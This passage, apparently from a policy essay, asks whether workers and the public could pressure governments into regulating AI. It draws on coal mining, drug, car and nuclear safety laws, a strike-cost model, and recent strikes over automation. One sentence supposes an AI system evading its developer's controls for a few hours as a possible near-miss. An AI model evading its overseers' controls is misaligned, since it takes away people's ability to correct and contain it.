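In April 2010 an explosion at Massey's Upper Big Branch mine, also in West Virginia, killed 29. That December the House voted 214 to 193 for a bill to strengthen enforcement, but the bill failed because the procedure used required a two-thirds majority. Republicans took control of the House the following month, and Congress never passed the bill or any later version of it.

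The different outcomes are better explained by how much each bill would have burdened the companies than by miners losing leverage between the two disasters. The union was already weak in 2006, and both mines were non-union. The MINER Act mostly concerned surviving an accident, and both the union and the National Mining Association, the industry's lobby, supported it. The 2010 bill would have given inspectors the power to subpoena documents, protected miners who reported hazards, and increased criminal penalties for operators. The industry opposed it. Even when miners had little power, public shock seems to have been enough to win rules that companies could live with, but not rules they wanted to stop. AI companies would want to stop many rules for advanced AI.

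The silica rule has had a similar history. In 2024 MSHA limited silica to 50 micrograms per cubic meter of air, about half the old limit for coal mines. The agency estimated that the rule would prevent more than 1,000 deaths and 3,700 illnesses, according to the Economic Policy Institute. Coal mines had to comply by April 14, 2025. Three days before that deadline, a federal appeals court suspended it at the request of the National Mining Association, according to the association's notice to members, *Clarification that Court Ordered Stay Prevents Enforcement of the Silica Standard* (Bridgeford and Krivokuca, 2025). MSHA took "no position" on the request, the law firm Fisher Phillips reports in *MSHA's Silica Rule Enforcement on Pause*.

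On November 10, 2026, MSHA proposed a replacement for its 2024 silica dust rule. The limit would stay at 50 micrograms, but the requirements for monitoring and medical checks would change (Occupational Health & Safety, *MSHA Proposes Changes to 2024 Silica Dust Rule for Mines*, 2026). MSHA says the changes are based on risk and would protect miners better. In *Trump-Vance admin's proposed silica dust rule decimates black lung protections*, a press release from the environmental group Appalachian Voices, Radmacher (2026) objects that a 21% margin for error would raise the effective limit to about 60 micrograms. Only samples taken by MSHA's own inspectors would count as evidence, and the group says the agency has too few staff to take them. The public will have 60 days to comment once the government formally publishes the proposal. For now, MSHA enforces only the standards that applied before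 2024.

Shortly before MSHA released the proposal, dozens of miners went to Washington to ask for a stronger rule, compared with the 40,000 people who went on strike for a dust law in 1969.

### Are union mines safer?

The history suggests that miners with a union got better protection, but too much else changed to isolate the union's effect. Morantz (2013), in *Coal Mine Safety*, compared union and non-union mines directly, using government records on more than 2,600 underground mines from 1993 to 2010. She adjusted for differences such as mine size, age, productivity, location and past safety record. For the later years, she also had confidential data on geology and mining methods.

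Union mines had 14 to 32% fewer traumatic injuries, such as fractures, burns and amputations, and 29 to 83% fewer deaths. The range for deaths is wide because there were only 353 in the whole period, including 75 in union mines.

Union mines also reported more injuries overall. Morantz thinks this apparent contradiction arises because non-union miners keep quiet about injuries that are easy to hide, perhaps because they fear for their jobs. A strained back may never appear in the records, but a crushed hand usually will, and a company can hardly conceal a death. Her results fit this explanation well, since union mines looked worst compared with non-union mines on the injuries that are easiest to hide and best on deaths.

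Earlier studies, using data from the 1970s, found either no benefit from unions or more injuries in union mines. Some relied on poor injury records or covered only a small region. But when Morantz applied one of the older methods to her own data, the results were broadly similar to her main ones, so flawed methods probably don't fully explain the difference. She suggests that the union may not have made mines safer until around 2000. The gap in traumatic injuries between union and nonunion mines was small from 1993 to 1998 and more than 30% after that.

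If so, the benefit appeared while the union was losing members and striking less, which counts against the view that safety depends mainly on the threat to stop work. By the 1990s the union employed trained safety staff and had committees in the mines and long experience with federal inspectors. These may have done more for safety than walkouts did. But they still required members with jobs, and they worked by enforcing a law that an earlier generation had gone on strike to get.

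The study can't prove that unions caused the difference. Morantz had no data on miners' experience or pay at each mine, and too few mines gained or lost a union for her to learn much from those changes. By the end of the period only 65 union mines were left in the data, and they may have survived because they were better run. But if dangerous mines are more likely to unionize, as most researchers believe, her figures understate the benefit.

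### If almost nobody were needed

Coal miners forced the government to act against a powerful industry even after their workforce had shrunk by two thirds. Mass job loss alone would therefore not end workers' leverage over AI. They would lose it only if the remaining workers were also unnecessary or could be replaced quickly when they stopped work. Coal operators never reached that point. Even the record output of 1997 required more than 18,000 miners in West Virginia.

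The miners whom machines had already replaced came closest to being unemployable. West Virginia had about 78,000 fewer mining jobs in 1968 than in 1950, and many of the people who lost those jobs moved away. McDowell County, once the state's leading coal producer, shrank from 98,887 residents in 1950 to 35,233 in 1990. Price notes that later strikes defended the benefits of working miners and did not try to win back lost jobs. But the people who left could find factory work in cities like Cleveland and Columbus, which was a better option than staying to protest. If AI could do most jobs everywhere, moving would not help, and nobody can tell from Appalachia what people would do then.

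Some people who could no longer work gained leverage through those who still did. In June 1970 Payne's group, the Disabled Miners and Widows of Southern West Virginia, called a strike over the treatment of disabled miners. Its members had no work to withhold, but more than 40,000 working miners walked out for them. People made unemployable by AI could perhaps do the same, as long as some workers were still needed and willing to act on their behalf.

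That willingness might be harder to find than it was in the coalfields. Working miners breathed the same dust as the men it had disabled, and could expect to need the same benefits one day. The few people still needed in an automated economy might be well paid and in no more danger from advanced AI than anyone else.

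## Who won the safety laws that protect the general public?

Miners and factory workers could stop the work that endangered them. Most people advanced AI might harm don't work for an AI company, so they are more like people who take badly tested medicines, drive unsafe cars or live near nuclear plants. The US government has tightened safety rules on all three without anyone going on strike for them. Unless unions applied pressure less visibly, these cases count against premise 3, that people's leverage made governments regulate unwilling industries, or at least against a version in which that leverage comes mainly from work.

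### How a scattered public can win

The political scientist James Q. Wilson, in *The Politics of Regulation* (1980), sorted policies by whether their costs and benefits fall on a few people or on many. A car safety rule costs a few manufacturers a lot and slightly lowers each driver's chance of dying, so the manufacturers will hire lobbyists to fight it, while few drivers will campaign for it. Wilson called the politics of such rules entrepreneurial because they usually pass only if a politician or advocate takes up the public's cause. This person uses a scandal or crisis to put the industry on the defensive and ties the bill to values that legislators don't want to be seen opposing.

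Pepper Culpepper's *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011) explains why public attention matters. It compares fights over corporate takeover rules in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan. When voters ignored the issue, managers usually got their way, because politicians had little reason to master a technical subject and deferred to the managers' expertise. Once an issue became prominent, politicians could lose votes over it, and lobbying and expertise counted for less.

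Both theories assume that politicians fear voters at elections, but neither requires those voters to have jobs. The theories therefore support the claim that people need leverage, but they imply that most of it comes from the vote.

### Two drug disasters

In the 1930s a bill to replace the weak drug law of 1906 sat in Congress for five years. The Food and Drug Administration's history, *Part II 1938 Food Drug Cosmetic Act*, describes an exhibit of harmful products that companies could legally sell. A reporter called it "The American Chamber of Horrors", but it did not get the bill passed. In the autumn of 1937, the S. E. Massengill Company sold a liquid version of a new antibacterial drug, made with a poisonous solvent. It killed 105 patients, many of them children (Wax 1995, *Elixirs, Diluents, and the Passage of the 1938 Federal Food, Drug and Cosmetic Act*). The law had not required Massengill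 to check whether the product was toxic.

Mothers of the victims wrote to President Franklin Roosevelt, and women's organizations rallied for the strongest possible law, according to ACSH, an American science advocacy group. In June 1938 Roosevelt signed the new act, which required companies to submit evidence of a new drug's safety to the government before selling it. Theodore Ellenbogen, a government lawyer who drafted later drug bills, said in the National Library of Medicine's *Theodore Ellenbogen* (1974) that this requirement had come in "almost accidentally".

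The next big change began as an attack on high drug prices. In late 1959 Senator Estes Kefauver opened hearings on the drug industry, and in 1961 he introduced a bill that would have weakened drug patents and made companies prove that their products worked. In *A Faded Passion*, Scroop (2007) finds no great public demand for a law at this stage. He quotes a journalist who said Kefauver's weakness was that "he has nobody for him but the people".

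Wilbur Cohen, who handled health legislation for President John F. Kennedy, frankly described what happened next in the National Library of Medicine's *Wilbur J. Cohen* (1974). The administration was busy with schools and health insurance for the elderly, and Kefauver's bill was "problem number 37". Cohen told Kennedy that it didn't have the votes. He privately negotiated amendments with a Republican aide and Lloyd Cutler, the drug industry's lawyer, to get some version out of committee. The historian interviewing Cohen thought the resulting 12 amendments had "sort of gutted the bill". Cohen defended the talks as the only way to pass anything, and he may have been right. But they fit Culpepper's description of business power well, since hardly anyone was watching and so Cohen had to find terms that the industry would accept.

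That changed in July 1962, when the Washington Post reported on thalidomide, a sedative that had caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, mostly in Europe. Frances Kelsey, an FDA medical officer, had refused to approve it in the United States, so most Americans avoided it, although the company seeking approval had already given doctors more than 2.5 million tablets for trials. Kefauver had alerted the press to the story to revive his bill. On August 1 Kennedy sent the Senate seven amendments that tightened the bill, and Congress passed the law that autumn, shortly before the midterm elections.

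Scroop finds it hard to imagine the law passing without thalidomide. But he points out that many of its provisions, including the requirement to prove that drugs work, had been in Kefauver's bill long before the scandal. Cohen told the National Library of Medicine he thought public outrage guaranteed some kind of law, but Congress could have satisfied it with a bill against thalidomide alone. The bill's most controversial provisions, on patents, were never restored. So a disaster can rescue an existing bill, but it may not restore everything the industry has bargained out of it.

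### General Motors investigates a critic

No single disaster led to the 1966 car law. Car accidents killed 49,000 Americans in 1965 and had killed 1.5 million since 1900, according to the Levin Center's *Abraham Ribicoff and the Traffic Safety Hearings* (2022). Manufacturers blamed drivers and roads. The federal government regulated the safety of trains, ships and aircraft, but left cars to the states, more than half of which had no inspection law.

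Senator Abraham Ribicoff opened hearings on traffic safety in March 1965. He had been Kennedy's health secretary during most of the fight over Kefauver's bill, and his chief counsel, Jerome Sonosky, had worked on that bill as Cohen's assistant. Lloyd Cutler, their opponent in that fight, was now representing the car companies, as Nader (2006) recalls in *NHTSA's Past and Potential*. Wilson's theory makes this overlap less surprising, because few people have both the skill and the motive to take on an industry for the public's benefit.

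Ralph Nader, a lawyer in his early thirties, advised Ribicoff's subcommittee without pay. In November 1965 he published *Unsafe at Any Speed*, which argued that manufacturers knew how to build safer cars and chose not to. One of its main targets was the Corvair, a General Motors car that Nader said tended to go out of control and roll over. The book sold steadily but was not yet a sensation.

General Motors then caused a scandal that helped Nader's cause. *A Moment in Time* (Weingroff, 2021) describes how private detectives working for the company asked Nader's friends and relatives why he wasn't married and whether he might be anti-Semitic. In February 1966, the day after Nader testified, two men followed him into a Senate office building. When Sonosky heard about it, he told Ribicoff, "I think a strong auto safety bill has been passed." The head of General Motors apologized at a televised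 hearing in March, and Nader's book became a bestseller.

President Lyndon Johnson had proposed giving the government discretion to set standards, starting with 1970 models. The car companies wanted to police themselves through a board of four of their presidents and an outside chairman, Time magazine reported that spring. Congress chose mandatory standards starting with 1968 models. The Senate vote was 76 to 0, and the final House vote was 365 to 0.

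Drivers put little economic pressure on the industry as a whole. According to Time, Corvair sales were running 30 to 40% below the previous year's, but total car sales in March 1966 set a record for any month. People evidently kept buying cars while supporting a law to make them safer. Legislators had reason to fear being recorded as voting with a company that had hired detectives to discredit its critic.

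The law lost its early force. Mashaw and Harfst, in *The Struggle for Auto Safety*, found that the new safety agency shifted from setting standards toward recalls of defective cars, which they consider largely symbolic. They blame the legal environment rather than pressure from the industry, which counts against explaining weak regulation entirely by who has leverage.

### Blocking nuclear plants

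Campaigners for safety faced a harder task with civilian nuclear power than with drugs or cars, because the government's Atomic Energy Commission was responsible for both promoting the industry and keeping it safe. Local residents and environmental groups therefore often went to court. In a 1971 case about the Calvert Cliffs plant in Maryland, a federal appeals court ruled that the commission had to properly weigh each plant's environmental effects. The ruling delayed licenses across the country. Three years later, Congress abolished the commission and gave responsibility for safety to a separate regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

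In March 1979, part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The accident killed nobody, but well over 100,000 people left the area. The regulator stopped issuing operating licenses for most of a year and then ordered changes to operators' training, control rooms and emergency planning.

The new rules on emergency planning gave local governments leverage because they could refuse to cooperate. In 1983 Suffolk County, New York, concluded that it could not safely evacuate people around the Shoreham nuclear plant, then under construction on Long Island, and refused to take part in any plan. Governor Mario Cuomo supported the county. The owner finished the plant, at a cost of more than $5 billion, but never ran it commercially. Residents exercised this leverage through the officials they had elected.

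The federal regulator could also override this kind of local veto. Massachusetts tried the same tactic against the Seabrook plant, just across the border in New Hampshire, but the regulator changed its rules to accept an evacuation plan written by the plant's owners, and Seabrook opened in 1990. A local veto would be weaker still against AI, because a developer that cannot build a data center in one county can usually run the same model from another.

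Opponents were only partly responsible for stopping nuclear construction. Utilities were already canceling reactors before Three Mile Island, because electricity demand was growing more slowly than expected and construction costs were rising. Lawsuits and new safety rules added to those costs, but no one can say exactly how many more plants would have been built without them.

### Where the unions stood

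If unions supported these laws behind the scenes, these cases would be weaker evidence that the public can win without workers' leverage. There is little sign of such support for drug safety legislation. Cohen describes the bargaining in detail and mentions no union taking part. Unions did care about drug prices, and some in New York set up drug programs for their members, but that is different from pushing Congress to pass a safety law.

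Unions were more visible in the campaign for safer cars. Jimmy Hoffa, the Teamsters' president, testified for mandatory standards and told senators that if officials had discretion "there wouldn't be any standards", Time reported. According to Ralph Nader's *Is a New Day Dawning for the United Auto Workers?*, Walter Reuther, who led that union, also backed car safety rules. But Reuther's successor, Leonard Woodcock, fought pollution standards and sided with General Motors against air bags. Nader called him the company's "best unpaid lobbyist". Woodcock's members depended on car sales for their living, and the same motive could lead workers at AI companies to oppose rules that would delay a product.

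Unions took both sides on nuclear power. A group that included the auto workers' union sued to stop the Fermi reactor near Detroit, but lost in the Supreme Court in 1961. Part of the reactor's fuel melted five years later. The building trades unions, whose members constructed the plants, generally supported nuclear power.

None of these unions played the role the Steelworkers did in 1970, when their lobbyist turned down weak versions of the workplace safety bill. But unions may have mattered less directly, by giving money and campaign workers to Democrats, who ran the committees that wrote the drug and car laws. The unanimous votes on the car bill suggest that Congress would have passed a car safety law even with fewer Democrats. But the committees determined how strong each bill was, and a Congress elected without unions' help might have settled for Johnson's original proposal or the industry's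 self-policing board. So these laws show that people can win protection without striking or threatening to strike, but they are weaker evidence that people could do it in a country where organized labor had disappeared.

### Lawsuits and insurers

A person doesn't need a job to sue. By October 1938, families of victims of the 1937 poisonings had collected more than $150,000 from Massengill, according to a Time article quoted in WorldHistory.us' *Origin of U.S. Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act*. That was more than the $16,800 the government fined the company for mislabeling the product, but it came to about $1,400 for each person killed, which was hardly enough to make every drug company careful.

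Lawsuits did more in the case of cars. General Motors faced more than 100 damage suits over the Corvair, and it said it had investigated Nader to find out whether he was working for the people suing. If that was the real reason, the suits helped cause the scandal that led to the law. Nader then sued General Motors himself, and evidence from that case showed that the company's lawyer had told a detective that it wanted to "shut him up". The company settled for $425,000 in 1970 without admitting wrongdoing, and Nader promised to spend what was left after expenses on monitoring General Motors. The Cato Institute's *Oversteer*, a critical history of car regulation, notes that the trial lawyers' association also published a report, "Murder by Motor", that criticized the government for doing too little.

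Insurers pay for accidents, but their record on supporting safety laws is mixed. According to Weingroff, Nader accused them of knowing about unsafe designs for years and of quietly accepting money from manufacturers to cover some claims. An insurer that can recover its costs in private, or raise its premiums, has less reason to demand a law. Some insurers later became a serious force for regulation. In 1983 State Farm won a Supreme Court ruling that the Reagan administration had acted unlawfully in scrapping a rule that required air bags or automatic seat belts. The auto workers' president had opposed a rule of this kind.

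A government can take this pressure away, as the United States did for nuclear power. In the 1950s private insurers would cover only $60 million of damage per plant, far less than a bad accident might cost, and companies were reluctant to build on those terms. Congress wanted reactors built, so it passed the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which added $500 million of government cover and capped the industry's liability at the combined $560 million. Without the act, the insurers' caution could have restrained the whole industry.

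Liability has further weaknesses as a substitute for workers' leverage over AI. American courts base damages partly on lost earnings, so people with no prospect of a job would be cheaper to injure. Victims also have to show which product caused the harm, which may be difficult after a cyberattack in which criminals used several AI models. For the largest catastrophes, damages could exceed everything the developer owns, so the threat of paying them would add little to the bankruptcy risk the company already runs. Suits and insurance are more promising for ordinary accidents, which could still reveal evidence of dangerous practices early. Premise 4 is therefore too strong if it says that only people's work and votes can penalize unsafe products, but suits and insurance leave the worst AI risks largely uncovered.

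### Would the same thing happen with AI?

Carpenter and Sin, in *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation* (2007), say scholars commonly observe that new regulation follows a crisis, tragedy or scandal. Advanced AI fits this pattern badly, because the worst accident might leave nobody able to pass a law afterward. But the shock doesn't have to be a catastrophe. Three Mile Island killed nobody, thalidomide did most of its harm outside the United States, and the immediate push for the car law came from a scandal about detectives. A near miss with AI might also lead to regulation.

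For an AI incident to lead to a safety law in this way, the public would have to understand it easily. Photographs showed the harm thalidomide had done, and people knew which drug had caused it. An AI system that evaded its developer's controls for a few hours might leave only technical records, most of them held by the developer. The law would also have to come quickly, because several generations of AI models can appear in 18 months. Congress took about that long to pass a car safety law after Senator Ribicoff's first hearing, and the standards applied only to cars made later.

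Lawmakers voted unanimously to regulate the car industry in 1966, even though it was enormous. That offers some reassurance about Amodei's concern that governments will go easy on AI because the economy relies on it. But car standards only made each vehicle somewhat more expensive. A rule that kept a company from releasing its best AI model would do much more harm to the company, and possibly to economic growth.

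The country also needed the people these laws protected as workers and taxpayers. Nobody in the three cases threatened to stop working or paying taxes, but Kulveit and colleagues theorize that a government's need for its people can influence it without any threat. There are hints of this in the car hearings. According to figures the Levin Center takes from the record, accidents cost about $8.1 billion a year, including $2.2 billion in lost wages. A government that placed no value on people's work would still have seen almost three quarters of that cost, in wrecked property, medical bills and insurance. Thalidomide's victims were newborn babies, whose work and taxes were decades away, so sympathy and fear of the voters explain the response to them better than economic need does.

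Still, the American government depended on its people throughout this period, so these cases can't show what it would have done if it hadn't. Better evidence would come from governments that are already funded by something other than their citizens' work, such as rentier states.

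## How much power does a strike keep when workers can be replaced?

Although the laws on drugs, cars and nuclear plants passed without strikes, strikes are a good test of premise 2, that unemployability reduces the disruption people can cause, because AI would weaken strikes more directly than any other kind of leverage. How much less disruption a strike causes depends on how much an employer can get done without the strikers.

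### What a strike costs the employer

Suppose a firm earns 100 a day, and its workers strike for a safety measure that would cost it 2,000 in total. Managers, replacements and machines keep a share *s* of its output going, so each day of the strike costs the firm 100(1 − *s*). Giving in is cheaper for the firm if the strike would otherwise last more than 20/(1 − *s*) days.

| Share of output kept (*s*) | Loss per day | Days before giving in is cheaper |
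|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90 | 22 |
| 0.5 | 50 | 40 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 200 |
| 0.99 | 1 | 2,000 |

Strikers can also hold out for only so long, because they are living on savings and strike pay. If they can last 60 days and the firm knows it, they win only when *s* is below about two thirds. Automation that raises *s* from 0.1 to 0.5 therefore doesn't change who wins, but a rise from 0.6 to 0.7 makes the strikers lose. So workers could keep most of their leverage for years and then lose it quickly.

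The model leaves out, among other things, the wages and materials a firm saves during a strike, the customers it may lose for good, and the risk that giving in invites another demand. AI could also make the firm richer. If the firm came to earn 1,000 a day, a strike at *s* = 0.9 would cost it 100 a day, as much as a complete stoppage did before. The coal miners of 1969 had a similar advantage because machines had greatly increased each miner's output.

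Still, the model captures what economists usually mean by union power. Naidu argues in *Worker Collective Action in the 21th Century Labor Market* that a union's power ultimately depends on its ability to threaten a firm's profits, and that even its number of members matters less.

### Strikes and unemployment

Economists have long studied what happens to strikes when jobs are scarce, though they have never observed mass unemployability. Albert Rees found in 1952 that American strikes were more common in booms than in slumps. In a boom, an employer has more sales to lose and fewer people to hire as replacements, and strikers can more easily find temporary work. Orley Ashenfelter and George Johnson found the same pattern in 1969, using quarterly figures for 1952 to 1967. Strikes were less frequent when unemployment was high and more frequent when workers' real wages had recently been growing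 slowly.

John Kennan's 1985 study of American manufacturing found that strikes tended to last longer in slumps. That fits the model, because an employer who loses little each day can hold out longer.

Strike counts are a poor measure of workers' power. A very strong union might hardly ever strike, because employers may give in to a threat they expect to succeed. Unemployment also explains only part of the long decline in American strikes. About 2.5 million workers took part in large stoppages in 1970, but only 425,500 did in 2019, a busy year by recent standards, even though unemployment was lower than in 1970. About 32,000 Americans went on strike in 2009, compared with 130,000 in 1881, when the workforce was much smaller (Reddy 2021, *There Is No Such Thing as an Illegal Strike*).

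The strikes that still happened may also have achieved less. Maxim Massenkoff and Nathan Wilmers found that American strikes brought wage gains before the early 1980s but not, on average, afterward. The evidence from recessions supports the direction of premise 2, but law and organization seem to have mattered at least as much as the number of people looking for work.

### Replacing the strikers

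On August 3, 1981, about 13,000 American air traffic controllers went on strike for higher pay and a shorter working week. They seemed almost impossible to replace, because training a controller took years and airliners could not fly safely without them. But federal law barred government employees from striking. President Ronald Reagan gave them 48 hours to return to work, then fired the more than 11,000 who did not.

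The Federal Aviation Administration had prepared for the strike. It cut flight schedules and staffed the control centers with supervisors, military controllers and the civilian controllers who had stayed at work. Within days, most scheduled flights were running. The union lost its right to represent controllers that autumn. The government needed years to rebuild the workforce.

Breaking the strike probably cost more than meeting the controllers' pay demands would have. The government was evidently determined not to be seen giving in to an illegal strike, and it could bear losses that would have ruined a company. A strike to force a government to regulate AI would face the same kind of opponent.

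Since the Supreme Court's 1938 *Mackay Radio* decision, private employers have been able to hire permanent replacements for workers who strike over pay or conditions, but not for those who strike over an employer's violation of labor law. Few did so at first. The practice spread in the 1980s, according to Naidu, who thinks banning it would do a lot to restore the strike.

Employers have already used AI in a small way to replace striking workers. During a strike at The Guardian in late 2024, journalists noticed odd headlines in the paper and learned that managers had used AI to write them. Vogt and Subasinghe, lawyers who work for labor organizations, describe this case and one from a few weeks earlier, when the head of the AI company Perplexity publicly offered his company's services to the New York Times during a strike by its technical staff. He later said he had meant technical support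 on a busy day, not replacements for the strikers, although technical support was the work the strikers normally did.

We can learn little about *s* from either case, because headlines are a small part of a newspaper's work and nobody has published an estimate of how much output AI saved. But both cases show that an employer can now find a substitute for some office work within days, without advertising for staff or bringing anyone past a picket line.

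American law has not settled whether an employer may permanently automate strikers' jobs. Gantt, writing as a Harvard law student, proposes that courts presume such automation is retaliation unless the employer shows a legitimate business reason. Vogt and Subasinghe think international labor law already points to a ban. A committee of the International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for work, has long treated hiring strikebreakers as a serious violation of workers' rights, except in essential services and acute national crises. However, the committee has never ruled on AI.

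Rules like these would help workers whose employers bring in AI during a dispute, but would do much less about automation that happens earlier. A firm that raises *s* from 0.3 to 0.9 in the ordinary course of business has usually broken no law, and its workers may then decide not to strike. The law professor Cynthia Estlund, whose work The Regulatory Review summarizes, argues that technology has already weakened American workers in this way, partly by making it cheaper for firms to contract work out.

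### When one task still needs people

Automation can also leave a few workers with enormous power. In a call center where AI answers 99 of every 100 calls, the remaining staff can stop only 1% of the work by striking, so *s* is 0.99. But if a factory has automated 99% of its tasks and every product still needs one step done by a person, a strike stops everything and *s* is 0. Most forecasts give the percentage of tasks that AI can do, which is a poor guide to how much power the last workers would have.

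A protest at the South Korean chipmaker Samsung allows an unusually direct comparison between factory lines that rely on workers to different degrees. On April 23, 2026, union members rallied over pay at the company's Pyeongtaek complex, and many skipped the night shift. Asia Business Daily's *Memory Line Production Output Drops by 18%* reports that output fell by 18.4% on the memory lines and by 58.1% on the foundry lines. Memory lines are highly automated and make large numbers of a few standard chips. Foundry lines make chips to other companies' designs, sometimes hundreds of them at once, and need skilled staff at various steps.

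Those figures imply an *s* of about 0.82 for memory and 0.42 for the foundry. In the worked example, memory workers would need to be able to hold out for 111 days and foundry workers for 34. The gap is large and in the direction the model predicts, but the comparison is rough, because the number of people absent from each line is unknown and a single night may be a bad guide to a long strike.

The union then threatened an 18-day strike. Forecasts of the damage varied widely. South Korea's central bank put the worst case at 30 trillion won (about $20 billion), and the government warned of up to 100 trillion, according to Tolomia (2026), in *South Korea's president is urging Samsung to reach a labor deal*. Analysts cited in TrendForce's *Samsung Strike Seen Contained on Revenue Impact* (2026) expected less than 1 trillion won in lost quarterly revenue if memory production slowed by 5%. Some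 of them thought a shortage might even raise chip prices enough to help Samsung, in which case a strike could cost the firm nothing while hurting its customers.

*Samsung avoids strike as workers approve massive bonus deal* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Samsung settled before the strike began, in a deal that made about 78,000 employees eligible for bonuses of roughly $370,000 each. Workers in one of the world's most automated industries still had leverage in 2026.

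The workers might have had trouble using that power for long. Days before the planned walkout, a court ordered Samsung's unions to keep key chip operations at normal staffing or pay fines of 100 million won a day. Samsung wanted about 7,000 people to stay at work, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Samsung union to press ahead with strike despite injunction, risk of fines*. Most of the union's 46,000 members could still have struck, but not those whose absence would do the most harm. The government could also have used emergency arbitration, which bans a strike for 30 days. A country has more reason to take away a small group's right to strike when it depends heavily on their work.

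Essential workers are also cheap to buy off when there are few of them. If 50 people could shut down the firm in the example, the firm could pay each of them 20 and spend only half of what the safety measure would cost. The Samsung deal showed a milder form of this problem. It favored the chip divisions so heavily that a smaller union of consumer electronics workers went to court to block it.

### Which workers could stop AI?

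Sociologist Beverly Silver's *Forces of Labor* (2003) describes car workers who had little marketplace power, because their skills were not rare, but much workplace power on the assembly line. When strikers occupied General Motors plants in Flint, Michigan, in the winter of 1936–37, the company's output fell from about 50,000 cars in December to 125 in the first week of February. The Supreme Court later let employers fire workers who occupied a plant, and companies moved production to places with weaker unions.

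AI threatens marketplace power first. Once an AI model has learned a skill, a company can copy the model as many times as it likes, so the skill is no longer scarce. Workplace power can last longer, as long as some step in the chain still needs a person.

The AI supply chain still has many such steps. Chip factories need technicians to maintain their equipment, and half-finished wafers spoil if left too long. Power stations need control-room operators, and power lines need repair crews after storms. Data centers need electricians to build them and technicians to replace failed parts. AI companies' researchers are also essential, at least for now.

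A strike would hurt AI companies differently at each of these points. Stopping the electricity supply would work fastest, but it would also cut off homes and hospitals, and international labor standards treat electricity as an essential service in which governments may forbid strikes. A data center without technicians would probably degrade over weeks as parts failed, and its owner could move some work elsewhere. A strike at a chip factory would slow the growth of AI, which might be what some safety campaigners want, but it would put little immediate pressure on anyone because existing chips would keep running.

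Many of the people who make advanced AI chips live in Taiwan and South Korea. They could impose large costs on American AI companies, but they can't vote in the United States and have no obvious reason to risk their jobs over American laws. Companies are also trying to automate physical work. Hyundai, which owns the robot maker Boston Dynamics, plans to put humanoid robots in its factory in Georgia starting in 2028.

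### Bargaining over the machines

Workers who still have leverage have used it to slow or shape their replacement. On October 1, 2024, about 45,000 dockworkers shut ports from Maine to Texas. They went back after three days with a 62% pay rise over six years, and left automation for later talks. The contract they agreed to in January 2025 kept a ban on fully automated equipment and tied some semi-automated cranes to additional jobs. Ships had few other places to unload, and the union also had political help. President Joe Biden declined to seek a court order ending the strike, and Donald Trump, then president-elect, publicly supported the union on automation.

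Hollywood's screenwriters were on strike for 148 days in 2023. The strike began on May 2, and the studios reached a tentative deal with the Writers Guild on September 24. By then the actors were also on strike. The studios could keep selling films and series they had already made, so the writers' strike reduced their income slowly. This made *s* high, at least for the first few months, which helps explain why the writers had to hold out so much longer than the dockworkers.

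Under the contract, AI cannot be a writer and nothing it produces counts as "literary material", which protects writers' credits and pay. Studios can still use AI, but they must tell writers when material they are given comes from it (Fortune, 2023). The 2026 contract kept these terms and also requires studios to notify the Guild when they license scripts for training AI (Broadcast, *More than 90% of writers’ guild vote in favour of new contract*). The Guild won this without a strike, but it was bargaining from a weaker position. Its statement, *WGA Ratifies 2026 Minimum Basic Agreement with AMPTP* (Writers Guild of America East, 2026), refers to "industry contraction".

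Hyundai's workers had more immediate power but got less on this issue. In July 2026 they began a series of stoppages, which Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Hyundai Motor workers stage first-ever strike over introduction of humanoid robot* (2026) describes as the first in the car industry to halt production over humanoid robots. The union insisted that no robot join the line without workers' consent, and it also wanted higher bonuses and a later retirement age.

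Hyundai Motor lost production of about 55,200 vehicles and more than 2.3 trillion won in sales over 60 hours of strikes, according to industry sources in The Korea Times' *Hyundai Motor, labor union tentatively reach wage deal* (2026). Hyundai's own estimate was lower, at more than 1 trillion won. The tentative deal included higher pay, a bonus of at least four months' base salary and 500 new technical jobs by 2028. AsiaOne's *Hyundai Motor's union reaches preliminary wage deal, averting more strikes* (2026) reports that, on AI, the two sides agreed only to discuss employment when the company starts new businesses.

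A strike that costs a company at least $700 million is strong. Either Hyundai valued its freedom to use robots more than all the money it conceded, or the union cared more about the money than about limiting robots. Both explanations are plausible, and both are discouraging for anyone who hopes strikes will win limits on AI. A demand that affects a company's future will cost it far more than the 2,000 in the worked example, and the company can usually offer workers something else instead.

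Nurses in New York did somewhat better, winning safeguards on AI and a 12% raise in a tentative deal to end a monthlong strike in February 2026, according to an Associated Press report in Fortune. Naidu thinks health care is one of the few sectors where workers can still raise employers' costs to intolerable levels. A smaller strike that spring at the investigative newsroom ProPublica, with AI among the issues, lasted 24 hours. About 150 staff there had by then been negotiating a first contract for more than two years, Poynter (2026) reported.

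### When the demand is for a law

All these strikers wanted something their employer could give them. A strike for AI safety regulation would usually be a political strike, in which the employer loses money but only the government can grant the demand. The strike affects politicians indirectly, through lost tax revenue, angry voters or companies urging them to settle. A walkout at a supermarket chain might put almost no pressure on Congress, even if the chain lost a lot of money.

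American law also protects such strikes poorly. Reddy explains that it favors "economic" strikes over "political" ones. Employers generally may not fire workers for striking over their own pay or conditions, but they may replace them. Workers who strike over something their employer doesn't control can also lose their protection from being fired, and most union contracts forbid strikes until the contract expires.

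A union that stops work at one company to pressure someone else may also be running an illegal secondary boycott. In 1980, American dockworkers protested the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan by refusing to handle Soviet cargo. The Supreme Court ruled in 1982 that their boycott was illegal even though its purpose was political. In a second case from the same protest, the Court held that federal judges generally could not order political strikers back to work at an employer's request. So an American union may be able to start a political strike, but it could owe damages afterward.

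Workers can sometimes get around this by tying a political demand to their own safety. Reddy describes bus drivers in Minneapolis who refused to take arrested protesters to jail after a police officer killed George Floyd in 2020. The drivers spoke of justice, but their union's president stressed their right to refuse dangerous work, which had firmer legal support. Nurses could make a similar case about an unreliable AI system in their hospital. Truck drivers would find it much harder to argue that their working conditions depend on whether a developer tests its models for knowledge of biological weapons.

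European countries differ widely in how far they allow political strikes. German courts accept a strike only if it aims at a collective agreement with an employer or employers' association, so a strike to make parliament pass an AI law would generally be unlawful. Italy's Constitutional Court ruled in 1974 that political strikes could be criminal only if they aimed to subvert the constitutional order or obstruct the lawful exercise of democratic powers. Italian unions regularly call one-day general strikes against government budgets.

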